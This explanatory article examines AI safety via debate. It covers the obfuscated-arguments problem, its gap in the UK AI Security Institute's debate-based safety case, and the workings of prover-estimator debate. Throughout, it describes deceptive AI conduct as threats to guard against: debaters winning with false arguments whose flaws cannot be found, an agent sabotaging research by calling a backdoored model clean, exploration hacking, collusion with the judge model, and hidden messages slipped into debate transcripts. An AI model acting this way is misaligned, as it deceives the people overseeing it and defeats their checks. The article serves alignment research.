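# Obfuscated arguments as an open gap in debate-based alignment safety cases

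## Debate, obfuscated arguments and safety cases

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, outlines how a developer might use debate training to argue that a very capable system is safe to deploy. The sketch depends on solving an open problem. A debater can sometimes make a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. If such arguments win or draw, debate training does not reliably reward honesty.

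### Work that people cannot grade

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human can contribute to training. For the easiest tasks, a person demonstrates and the system imitates. For others, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, a person cannot perform the task but can grade an attempt. For a third group, grading fails too, because the work is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out flaws, but the reported flaw and the reply to it may be as hard to judge as the original work.

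*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Its instructions are loose, and many of its choices have several defensible options. Some requirements go unstated, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to detect this from the finished paper. Bad grading can also do lasting damage. Li and colleagues cite coding systems that learned to edit test cases so that the tests always passed, some of which went on to behave dishonestly on tasks unrelated to code.

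### The debate game

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner, so the game is zero-sum. The debaters may choose the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

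A complete case for or against an answer would be a tree of every argument, every reply to it, and every reply to those replies, which no human could read. A debate follows one path through the tree, and its result is evidence about the rest only because strong opponents chose that path. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

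Recursive debate applies this to claims that have parts. One debater, by convention Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The other, Bob, picks one to dispute, and Alice splits that one in turn, until the disagreement is small enough for a human to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. Alice submits a large change to a program and claims it is correct. Bob objects that one function returns the wrong value on a particular input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step on that input. Bob then disputes one step, a call to a function in an outside library, which he says does not behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented.

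A person can look up the version number in a minute without having read the change. Bob was free to attack any of the thousands of lines of code, so if he reliably finds a real flaw whenever there is one, his failed objection at the end of the path is good evidence that the rest of the code is sound. If he cannot do that, the person learns only the version number.

### What makes an argument obfuscated

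An obfuscated argument is a flawed argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists. ("Know" here means only that a system can reliably produce the right answer.) Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (December 2020) contains the first full statement of the problem, which arises under three conditions. First, a small number of false steps is enough to ruin the argument. Second, the argument has so many steps that an ordinary search is unlikely to hit a false one. Third, neither debater can tell where the false steps are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

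Length alone does not make an argument obfuscated. Even if a proof runs to thousands of pages, a debater who can identify the first false lemma will still win. A long argument is also not a problem if it fails only when many of its steps are false. If at least a tenth of the steps must be false for the argument to fail, checking thirty random steps of a failed argument will find a false one about 96% of the time. But if one false step in a million is enough, thirty random checks will almost always miss it.

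Persuasive falsehoods differ from obfuscated arguments because they depend on the judge making mistakes. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and a debater could exploit that. Better judges would help with this problem but not with obfuscated arguments, which can succeed even when the judge rules correctly on every step the debaters raise, because the false step never comes up.

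Ambiguity is a separate problem, and Barnes and Christiano had a remedy for it but not for obfuscation. A debater who makes a vague statement early on can later claim whichever meaning is convenient. In their remedy, called cross-examination, a copy of the debater is saved at the moment of the statement, and the opponent can ask that copy what it meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the debate went on to pursue, so it cannot tailor its answer.

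### The primality example

The standard illustration comes from arithmetic and works with a number as small as 221. A theorem of Fermat's implies that if 221 were prime, 2 raised to the power 220 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 221. The actual remainder is 16, so 221 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but the calculation does not indicate what those factors are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the Miller-Rabin test, a refinement of the same idea, in their version of the example.

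Alice nevertheless claims that 221 is prime. Every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is a little under 15. So Alice splits the numbers from 2 to 14 into four intervals (2 to 4, 5 to 7, 8 to 10, and 11 to 14) and claims that none of them contains a factor of 221. The split is valid because 221 would be prime if all four subclaims were true. Bob has run the test, so he can be sure that one of the subclaims is false.

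If Bob disputes the interval from 11 to 14, Alice must split it again, and two rounds later the debate reaches the claim that 13 does not divide 221. The judge does the division, gets 17, and Bob wins. But if Bob disputes one of the other three intervals, that claim and every claim below it are true, so Alice wins even though she argued for something false.

This hardly matters with 221, because Bob can try all thirteen candidates. Barnes and Christiano instead use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. A computer can show in moments that it is composite, because the work in a primality test grows only modestly with the number of digits. But there are more than 10^308 candidate factors below its square root, and nobody knows an efficient way to search them. The security of RSA encryption relies on this. If Alice halves the range each time and Bob guesses, he has to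 guess right about a thousand times in a row. To do better, he would in effect have to factor the number.

Alice cannot factor the number either, but she doesn't need to, because she can write "no factor in this interval" without effort and without knowing which interval makes the statement false. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why recursive debate then fails to save Bob the work it was supposed to. When Alice splits the whole range up to the number into intervals, at most two of them contain a factor, so Bob has to check every interval.

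Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little, and judges could learn to reject arguments of this type. Barnes and Christiano worried about cases where honest and dishonest arguments look alike. When an honest debater makes a long, correct argument in which every step matters, a dishonest opponent can claim that it contains an error that is hard to find. The honest debater may be unable to convince the judge that a real error would have been found by now. The judge therefore hears the same exchange whichever side is lying, with one debater vouching for a complicated argument and the other insisting that it probably contains a mistake. In the human debates on physics questions that led to the 2020 post, the researchers could, as far as they could tell,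 construct such arguments for every question they had studied.

Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Even a draw is a problem, because the game is meant to penalize dishonest answers in training, and a debater who can always force a draw avoids the penalty.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The 2018 mathematical analysis could not reveal any of this because it placed no limit on the computing power of the two AI debaters. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a fast algorithm and proved that, under these assumptions, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

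One of their own examples shows how much depends on the assumption. The question is how many primes there are below some large number. Alice gives a count for the whole range and another for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the total is false, at least one of the half-range counts must be false, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, and so on down to a single number, which the judge tests for primality. This is nearly the same as the debate about 221. It works only if Bob knows the true count in every range that comes up, and the best known way of counting primes takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The theorem assumes Bob has these counts, however long they would take to compute. A debater with that much computing power could also factor RSA-2048 immediately. Obfuscated arguments don't arise for debaters with unlimited computing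 power, because they can find every flaw.

The 2018 paper already considers whether a debater might slip in a statement with a hidden flaw that the opponent fails to point out, and Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with noting years earlier that the best play in a debate may be computationally out of reach. The new finding in 2020 was that a dishonest debater could often create such situations deliberately, in ordinary language. Nobody had expected real systems to have unlimited computing power, but the hope was that a trained model would have compact representations of a problem that would guide it through an argument far too large to write out. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was overly optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, one can essentially trust only conclusions that the same amount of power is enough to verify.

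One response is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which Alice writes out the entire argument in steps that a human could judge, and Bob points to a false one. The honest side then needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge answers a small, fixed number of questions. But the written argument can be very long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that, in the software example, Alice would have to document fully how and why every piece of the code works. Another of their protocols, prover-estimator debate, keeps the recursion and has Bob assign probabilities to Alice's subclaims.

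### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. Under it, a case for a research assistant in a sealed data centre would not cover the same model with access to the internet. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. AISI accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI systems much more advanced than today's. Its researchers instead write sketches, which assume some results that do not exist yet in order to see which of them the argument depends on most.

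Buhl and colleagues present their sketch in the "claims, arguments, evidence" format. A claim is a statement about the system, and the top-level claim is that the system is safe in its deployment. An argument explains why certain subclaims or pieces of evidence are enough to support a claim. If an argument breaks a claim into subclaims, the author must also show that they are adequate, unless the claim follows from them logically. Claims that are not broken down further rest directly on evidence, such as a proof, an experimental result or a survey of experts. The format also includes defeaters, which are possible facts that, if true, would undermine a piece of evidence or a step in the case.

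For example, a developer might use trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers to support the claim that human judges make few systematic errors. One defeater is that judges who do well on mathematics may do worse on questions that nobody can check. The developer then has to rule this out or explain why it does not matter.

The debate-based safety case also uses the term exploration hacking, which means that a model avoids well-rewarded behaviour during training so that training does not reinforce that behaviour. For example, a debater that never tried a certain strong counterargument could finish training with steady scores and appear to have no better arguments left.

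A deployment is low-stakes if a few bad decisions can do only a little damage before retraining (Christiano, 2021, *Low stakes alignment*). In such a deployment, only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, because developers can collect its mistakes and train on them before anything irreversible happens.

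## How the UK AI Security Institute's safety case depends on solving obfuscation

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues covers one deployment, in which an AI company uses its own language model to do AI research, including alignment research. The model is somewhat better than people at this work, but not extremely so. Staff ask it conceptual and empirical questions, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its context, but not questions that depend on value judgements. A typical question would take a person in 2025 five to fifteen days, excluding computing time.

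### Two copies of one model

The company runs two copies of the model. The oracle-only copy helps staff brainstorm, set priorities and design studies, but it cannot run code, and the company logs its conversations. The agent copy works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send it a question, and it can use the machines freely for a fixed period, for example twelve hours. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre before the next question.

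This leaves the agent few ways to do harm. It could send out a false paper, hide malicious code in its output, or escape from the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues analyse only the first, which they call research sabotage. The agent might fake data, run misleading experiments, or leave bugs in the paper's code. The oracle would need a similar argument, covering dangers such as persuading or blackmailing staff, and the developer would also have to show that the two copies do not coordinate.

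Suppose staff ask the agent whether another model contains a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it write insecure code. The model does contain one, but the agent's paper concludes that it does not, and the company deploys the model.

The company relies on debate to prevent this. Debate training is supposed to teach the model to give correct answers, which is all that "honesty" means in the sketch. A model of human judgement decides who wins each debate. The debates continue after deployment, on questions such as whether an action was the right next step, and developers regularly train the model further on the results (online training). As a stricter check on finished papers, developers train a version of the model to assess papers and have it debate each one several times. The company uses a paper only if it survives every debate.

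### The four key claims

The argument for safety has four key claims. Buhl and colleagues number every claim with the prefix C and every piece of evidence with the prefix E.

| Key claim | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game (C2.1) | A proof that efficient debaters exist at such an equilibrium; signs that further training brings little improvement; an exploration guarantee, which nobody yet knows how to obtain |
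| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases (C2.2) | A proof that debate gives the same verdicts as a far larger process; reasons to think that those verdicts are true |
| The error rate does not drift past a set limit during deployment (C2.3) | Online training |
| The deployment tolerates that error rate (C1.2) | Threat modelling, and a calculation of how many bad actions the agent could take |

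Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium when neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A policy covers everything the trained model would do across all debates, so playing a single debate well is not enough. To rule out exploration hacking, the developer needs an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that a model is not missing substantial reward by leaving strategies untried.

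The error rate is the share of the system's outputs or actions that are wrong. Its bound at the end of training, ε′, is slightly lower than its limit for deployment, ε, which leaves some room for drift. C2.2 supplies the bound on the error rate, online training has to keep it from rising, and the argument about deployment uses it to calculate how much damage the agent could do.

Buhl and colleagues describe their sketch as the first to use theory about training, rather than test results, as its central evidence. Pfau (2025) explains the reasons for this approach in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from shortly before the sketch came out. Test sets cannot cover every case in advance, and proving that a model obeys its specification on every input seems too hard. The alternative is to prove that the system is honest if training has converged, and then to collect evidence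 that it has. Pfau hoped that the same subproblems would still matter if a developer replaced debate with another oversight method.

### The full debate tree as a stand-in for truth

C2.2 can't be checked directly, because people don't know the right answers to most of the questions the system is for. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process, M, that works through the complete tree of arguments and replies, with a simulated human judge ruling on every path. They hypothesize that M would give correct answers to questions in this domain. Running M would take far too much computation, and debate is meant to reach the same verdict with much less.

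For the number 221, M amounts to trying all thirteen candidate factors, so it returns the right verdict. For the question about the hidden trigger, M would try every phrase that might be the trigger and eventually find the right one.

Buhl and colleagues split C2.2 into two subclaims:

- **C3.4:** at equilibrium, the system's outputs are the same as slightly perturbed outputs of M.
- **C3.5:** for most tasks, all slightly perturbed outputs of M are true.

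The words "slightly perturbed" are included because training never reaches an exact equilibrium. A developer can at best hope for the verdict M would give if the probabilities of some subclaims were slightly different.

The developer needs both subclaims. If debate reproduces M perfectly, the system will also repeat M's mistakes, and even an M that is always right does not help if debate fails to reproduce its verdicts.

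### Where obfuscation enters

Obfuscated arguments undermine C3.4. Suppose both debaters have seen enough tampered models to recognise one reliably, but neither can work out which phrase is the trigger. Alice claims that the model is clean, divides the possible phrases into groups, and claims that each group is harmless. Bob can be confident that one of these claims is false, but he doesn't know which. He picks a group, the debate narrows to a single phrase, the judge tries it, and nothing happens. Debate therefore returns the verdict "clean", although M would have tried all the phrases and returned the opposite verdict.

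Buhl and colleagues call this the primary failure mode for C3.4. To support C3.4, they want a proof that the protocol successfully approximates M, whichever protocol the developer uses. They label this evidence E4.3. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished in May 2025. They were optimistic that it could avoid obfuscated arguments but described this as an open question, so E4.3 was still a hoped-for result.

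It is reasonable to ask for a proof there because experiments can measure the problem only on questions with known answers, where a developer can count the false arguments that won. On the questions the system is for, the developer, like the debaters, sees an obfuscated argument only as a long argument in which nobody has found a flaw. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a critique from safety engineers and a lawyer, objects that alignment safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. The debate sketch partly avoids this objection because its central evidence concerns how the system is trained. Without E4.3 it would not, because failing to find a flaw in an argument that may be obfuscated is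 very weak evidence that it has none.

The developer cannot avoid the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Such debaters would match M, but training could not produce them. The safety case needs debaters that match M and are also efficient, so its equilibrium claim, C2.1, requires that an efficient pair of debaters exists. Bob may need more computation than Alice, but only by a polynomial factor, a multiple that grows at a manageable rate as problems get larger.

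The second relevant evidence slot, E5.5, is under C3.5. To show that slightly perturbed outputs of M are still true, the developer has to show that small changes to the probabilities of subclaims do not change the conclusion, a property called stability. The argument about 221 is not stable, because one mistaken division, by 13, would change the verdict from composite to prime. Buhl and colleagues left E5.5 blank because they were not sure how to support the stability claim.

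Buhl and colleagues expect that most protocols that avoid obfuscated arguments will only approximate M, and so will require M to be stable. A proof for E4.3 could therefore depend on a condition that nobody knows how to verify. They suggest that a developer might convert an unstable M into a stable process, M*, but would then have to show that M* gives almost the same outputs as M.

The gap in E5.5 is less worrying for safety than a gap in E4.3. Buhl and colleagues say that prover-estimator debate returns no answer to an unstable question, so the developer loses a useful answer but does not receive a false one. The loss could still be large. UK AISI's alignment team says in its research agenda, published the same month, that most computations in practice will include at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may begin by spelling out what the question means, and a mistake there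 ruins everything that follows.

### If obfuscated arguments pay

In the same agenda, UK AISI says that if the obfuscated arguments problem remains unsolved, theory predicts debate will not converge to approximate honesty, because in some debate games honesty is intractably harder than deception.

If obfuscated arguments win or draw often enough to be worth making, C2.1 may still be true. Training can reach an equilibrium, but one where Alice gives false answers when she can hide the flaw. More thorough training could make this worse, since a better-trained Alice is more likely to have discovered how to obfuscate. Buhl and colleagues note that exploration does not necessarily improve outcomes when the reward function is bad.

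An exploration guarantee would not reveal the problem either. In an online forum discussion of a version of the sketch posted by UK AISI, one of its writers explains how the guarantee is supposed to detect collusion. If Bob deliberately ignores a flaw, he could earn more by pointing it out, so evidence that no debater has a much better strategy available is evidence against collusion. But when the flaw is obfuscated, Bob has no better strategy that is computationally feasible for him. Buhl and colleagues propose one test in which Bob keeps training against a fixed Alice to see whether her reward falls. Against an obfuscated argument, the extra training helps Bob little, so Alice's reward holds steady, just as it would if she were honest.

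Without C3.4, the error bound also loses its support. The claim that the system is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases rests on C2.2, which depends on C3.4. The true error rate might still be low, perhaps because few research questions lend themselves to obfuscated arguments or because debaters rarely come across such arguments in training. But the developer would need separate evidence for that, and the sketch contains none.

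The errors might also occur in the worst places. UK AISI points out that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random, but in the worst case for safety, the model controls where they occur. A model that can make obfuscated arguments has some of that control, because it can answer honestly where a flaw would be easy to find and falsely on questions like the one about the trigger, where searching for the flaw is hopeless.

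Buhl and colleagues rely on online training because it keeps the model under the same pressure towards truthfulness in deployment as in training. But if obfuscated arguments can win debates, training rewards winning answers whether or not they are true, and online training continues to do so in deployment. An agent that happened to start deployment honest would then get less reward than a dishonest one on some questions, and further training could push it towards the dishonest answers.

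Repeating debates about a finished paper helps catch some flaws, but not obfuscated ones. If each debate had an even chance of exposing a flaw, only about one false paper in a thousand would survive ten debates. If the chance were one in a million, ten debates would expose only about one false paper in a hundred thousand, and the developer would see the rest pass every check.

The deployment calculation takes the error rate as an input and compares the expected number of bad actions with the number needed for a disaster. If the error rate is wrong, the result gives no assurance, however carefully the developer has built the datacentre.

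### Gaps that the full tree would not close

Two other problems under C2.2, both concerning C3.5, are easy to confuse with obfuscation. Running M in full would expose an obfuscated argument, but it would not resolve either of these problems.

One problem is systematic human error. Suppose Bob picks the right phrase and the model writes insecure code in front of the judge, but the judge does not recognise that it is insecure. M makes the same mistake, since it uses the same judge at the end of every path. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out over training, so they are concerned with errors that consistently lean one way. A developer has to show that people's judgements are close enough to reality and that the model of human judgement is close enough to people, but nobody knows how close is enough. The judge model might also misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps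 in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether it is capable of this, but leave open whether such a test would be convincing if the judge model were very capable. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

On the forum, a commenter raised the related worry that debaters could lead judges, real or simulated, to kinds of questions they had never considered. The institute replied that a protocol could assume people are right most of the time on familiar questions and report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. In the discussion of its agenda, UK AISI describes a more specific version, in which the designer assumes that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions and the protocol reports uncertainty whenever errors on such a share could reverse the answer. This still requires a large assumption about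 people, and it would add to the questions that debate cannot answer.

The other problem is that a term can change meaning between subclaims. Alice claims that the model doesn't misbehave on any phrase. For half of the phrases, she takes "misbehave" to mean writing insecure code, and for the other half, which contains the trigger, she takes it to mean refusing to answer. Both subclaims are true under these definitions. Each judge sees one small question and answers it correctly, so the false conclusion is accepted. M consults judges only at the ends of paths, so it may not detect the inconsistency either.

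Cross-examination was designed to catch this kind of inconsistency. Buhl and colleagues favour prover-estimator debate because of obfuscation, but it does not include cross-examination and so has no known defence against shifting terms. They hope a later protocol can combine the two.

A more basic doubt about M is that some true conclusions may rest on intuition built up from many examples, which nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument. Buhl and colleagues think this is especially plausible in AI research, where much depends on taste in choosing problems. One forum commenter went further and called it very unclear whether the idealised process would find the truth in the cases that matter. A proof for E4.3 would show that debate agrees with M, but someone would still have to show that M is right.

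### The verdict of Buhl and colleagues

Buhl and colleagues conclude that "the argument in this sketch is not strong with current techniques". Developers would need much better techniques before they could rely on such an argument. In the forum version, UK AISI adds that its researchers are not confident the gaps in the argument can be closed.

The UK AI Security Institute's team was more worried about other gaps in the safety case than about obfuscation. They call the missing exploration guarantees a major gap. In the forum discussion, one of the sketch's writers agrees that the low-stakes claim, C1.2, is its weakest part and describes it as a stop-gap, because the team eventually wanted to deal with high-stakes deployments. For obfuscation, they at least had a protocol. But a better exploration guarantee or a better datacentre would not make up for a failure of C3.4, because a fully trained,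 closely contained agent can still write a false paper that passes every debate.

The safety case lists open problems in five parts, the longest of which concerns better debate protocols. A better protocol would avoid obfuscated arguments, not require stability, and need little enough compute for ordinary training to find its equilibrium. It should also detect shifting definitions and limit systematic human error, for instance by letting debaters block questions on which they expect people to be biased.

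They also call for experiments. Most earlier experiments used a single reading-comprehension dataset, QuALITY, and simple debates with little recursion, so it was unknown whether obfuscated arguments emerge in practice as theory predicts, or whether instability is a real obstacle. In its agenda, UK AISI asks for a dataset to test whether obfuscated arguments emerge.

The remaining parts are exploration hacking, high-stakes deployments, and the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour. In a high-stakes deployment, C1.2 fails by definition, and C2.3 fails because online training comes too late if a single error can do serious harm. Even if the agent answered every question honestly, the developer would still need to know how far that honesty carries over to its behaviour while conducting research.

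### Developments since the sketch

The institute's page for the sketch by Buhl and colleagues shows only the original paper, with no revision. Neither the institute nor Google DeepMind nor any other developer appears to have published a later safety case built on debate. Researchers have instead worked on individual parts of the argument.

The most direct progress is on E4.3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, released prover-estimator debate in June 2025 and have since corrected an error in its main theorem. Li and colleagues (2026) propose a newer protocol whose guarantees hold in the worst case rather than on average. Both papers treat obfuscation as the central obstacle, and either could supply the proof that the sketch requires, but neither covers the rest of the safety case.

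Irving, who worked on both the sketch and prover-estimator debate, has left the institute. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him in 2026, describes him as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation that researches superintelligence alignment. Resolution argues in its founding post that no large organisation has focused on alignment theory.

A later paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), describes a further problem that E4.3 would not solve. Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. The paper studies a debate with cross-examination in which one debater, Alice, reports a series of probabilities and the rules tolerate small inaccuracies. She can adjust each report within that tolerance to convey information unrelated to the question. The amount per round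 may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the verdict is correct.

This differs from obfuscation because the debate reaches the correct answer. Buhl and colleagues had already raised a related danger, that an agent could sabotage research over a long period with statements that are misleading but not false. Pfau gives the example of a model whose answers are all reasonable but steer researchers away from a direction it has identified as promising. Holland and colleagues propose an added check for discrepancies that persist across rounds. The check limits the strategy they studied but gives the verifier more work, and it does not guarantee that a transcript conveys nothing else.

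The institute has also tested models directly for research sabotage. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. Buhl and colleagues had suggested combining their argument with behavioural evidence of this sort, so that a flaw in one would not invalidate the whole case. But testers can confirm sabotage only when they can recognise it, so a result like this provides little evidence about incorrect research whose flaw nobody can find.

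## What the proof for prover-estimator debate guarantees

Prover-estimator debate has the proof closest to what Buhl and colleagues wanted for E4.3. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob picks the subclaim to dispute, so he loses if he can't tell which one is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead ask Bob only to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then has to identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, she can't do this reliably and gets almost no reward.

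### How a debate runs

Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes or a no at Bob's odds, and Alice gets a small opening reward if it agrees with her answer. Several rounds follow, each with five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims. A rule fixed in advance turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the claim, for example "true if every subclaim is true".
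3. Bob takes the subclaims in order and gives each one a probability of being true, which may depend on how the earlier ones came out. A random draw settles each subclaim at Bob's odds.
4. The rule turns the drawn answers into a verdict on the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse. If she said "about right", it is zero.
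5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim of the next round, along with the probability Bob gave it.

Step 4 penalizes Bob for contradicting himself. Suppose he gave a claim a probability of 0.2, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 0.7. If Alice said that 0.2 was too low, she gains 0.5 on average, and Bob loses whatever she gains. If she said it was too high, she loses 0.5 on average.

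In the last round, a human replaces the random draws. Alice writes out the small piece of argument that the debate has reached without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to the path that led there. The human judges that piece, and Alice's reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's verdict and whether she correctly predicted the direction of the difference.

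Later rounds count for more. If there are two rounds of splitting and the weight quadruples each time, the opening reward has weight 1/64, the two rounds have weights 1/16 and 1/4, and the human judgement has weight 1. A dishonest Bob can lie consistently for a while, but eventually either he or the human has to tell the truth. The growing weights are meant to ensure that an honest Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

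### When neither debater can find the flaw

Suppose Alice falsely claims that 221 is prime, and neither debater can do the divisions. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0, and Alice gets no opening reward. She splits the candidate factors into the same four intervals as before and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these subclaims is false, and neither debater knows which.

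Bob gives each subclaim a 1/4 chance of being false, but he also has to avoid contradicting himself. If he treated the four subclaims as independent, all of them would come out true about 32% of the time, or (3/4)⁴, and Alice could profit by saying that his probability of 0 for "prime" was too low. The protocol therefore lets his probabilities depend on earlier draws. He gives the first subclaim a 3/4 chance of being true. As long as all the earlier ones have come out true, he gives the second 2/3, the third 1/2, and the fourth 0. Once one comes out false, he gives all the later ones a probability of 1. Each subclaim still has a 3/4 chance overall, but exactly one of the four always comes out false, which agrees with his view that 221 is composite.

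Alice now has to pick an interval and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. Suppose a human then checks that interval. If she said "too low", she gains 1/4 in the three cases out of four where the interval contains no factor and loses 3/4 in the one case where it does, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she said "too high", and giving the round more weight doesn't change that.

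Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the general case, in which one unknown subclaim out of q is false. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q chance of being false. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his probability is off by only 1/q. If she obfuscates again in the next round, it is off by at most 1/q². With a hundred subclaims, these errors are 1% and 0.01%.

For less tidy arguments, the proof relies on indistinguishability, which means that, on average over questions, Alice can't tell the true answers to the subclaims from answers drawn at Bob's odds. If she could reliably find his mistakes, she could tell the two apart. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a change to a program that puts all its logic into one giant function. The reviewer, and perhaps the author too, can be fairly sure that the function has bugs without being able to point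 to one. Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims that the parts work, and she has no reliable way to show that any of them is too low.

### Stable arguments

A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose Alice correctly claims that 223 is prime. The candidate factors are again the numbers from 2 to 14, and she uses the same four intervals. Bob can give "prime" a probability of 0 and repeat his estimates for 221. He is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 1/4 on each subclaim, and his estimates don't contradict one another. With a hundred subclaims, he would be off by only 1% on each. Although Alice is right throughout, she can gain only from these small errors.

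An honest Alice therefore needs an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't add up to a large error about the conclusion. Stability, written ρ, measures this. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's overall probability for each subclaim is within δ of the truth, his draws give the wrong conclusion with probability at most ρδ, however he correlates the errors.

Suppose nine sources all support a claim, and Bob can make each one false in at most 10% of draws. If a majority is enough to support the claim, he has to make at least five sources false in the same draw to reverse the conclusion. He can do this in at most 18% of draws, so ρ is 1.8. If the claim needs all nine, he only has to make one source false per draw, so he can reverse the conclusion in 90% of draws and ρ is 9.

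In the corrected proof, each round has ρ times the weight of the one before. If Bob is wrong about the current claim by some amount, then to stay consistent he has to be wrong about at least one subclaim by at least 1/ρ of that amount. Alice picks that subclaim, and the next round counts ρ times as much, so Bob gains nothing by shrinking his error. In the example with weights from 1/64 to 1, a Bob who is completely wrong about the main claim keeps the opening reward of 1/64 but loses at least 1/16 by the end.

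### The two theorems

In the theorems, L(x) is the correct answer to a question x, A(x) is Alice's answer, and V is her total reward from a debate. E means an average, P means a probability, and d is the number of rounds of splitting. Theorem 6.1 has two halves, given here in the form proved in the appendix of the July 2026 version.

The first half is completeness. Suppose that Alice has a ρ-stable argument on all but a share γ of questions, and that, again with exceptions of at most γ, she can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. Then she has an honest strategy such that, on at least a share 1 − 2γ of questions,

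E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. In words, an honest Alice with good arguments can secure a small positive reward.

The second half is soundness. For every strategy that Alice might adopt, and for any margin η greater than zero, there is a Bob of limited size for whom, averaged over questions,

E[V] < P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η.

So Alice can't earn much more than her share of correct answers justifies. In the example, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, or about 0.016, while one who is right on 60% of questions earns at most about 0.009, plus the margin, against this Bob.

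Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves. If stable arguments that Alice can answer for exist on nearly all questions, then at equilibrium

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

Here ε is a tolerance that the designer chooses, whereas Buhl and colleagues use ε for the error limit in deployment. If the tolerance is 0.1%, Alice is wrong on less than 0.5% of questions. In the safety case, 5ε would be the bound on the error rate at the end of training (ε′).

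The factor of five is the sum of three allowances, each measured against the reward of 1/ρ^(d+1). An honest Alice might lose 2ε of this reward because she lacks a suitable argument on some questions. Bob's margin adds another ε. Training reaches equilibrium only approximately, which adds the remaining 2ε. If Alice were wrong on a share of 5ε or more of the questions, she could earn more by switching to the honest strategy, so training would not yet be at equilibrium.

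Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol needs stability "only for usefulness, not safety". The soundness bound holds whether or not Alice's argument is stable, and even if nobody can answer her subclaims. If Alice argues for a false answer, a fragile argument can't earn her what an honest Alice would earn. Without stability, however, Alice might earn just as little for a correct answer, because a dishonest Bob can treat true but fragile arguments as he treated 223. She then has little reason to prefer the correct answer. Soundness alone therefore doesn't make the system honest, but it does ensure that a dishonest system earns too little to pass for an honest one.

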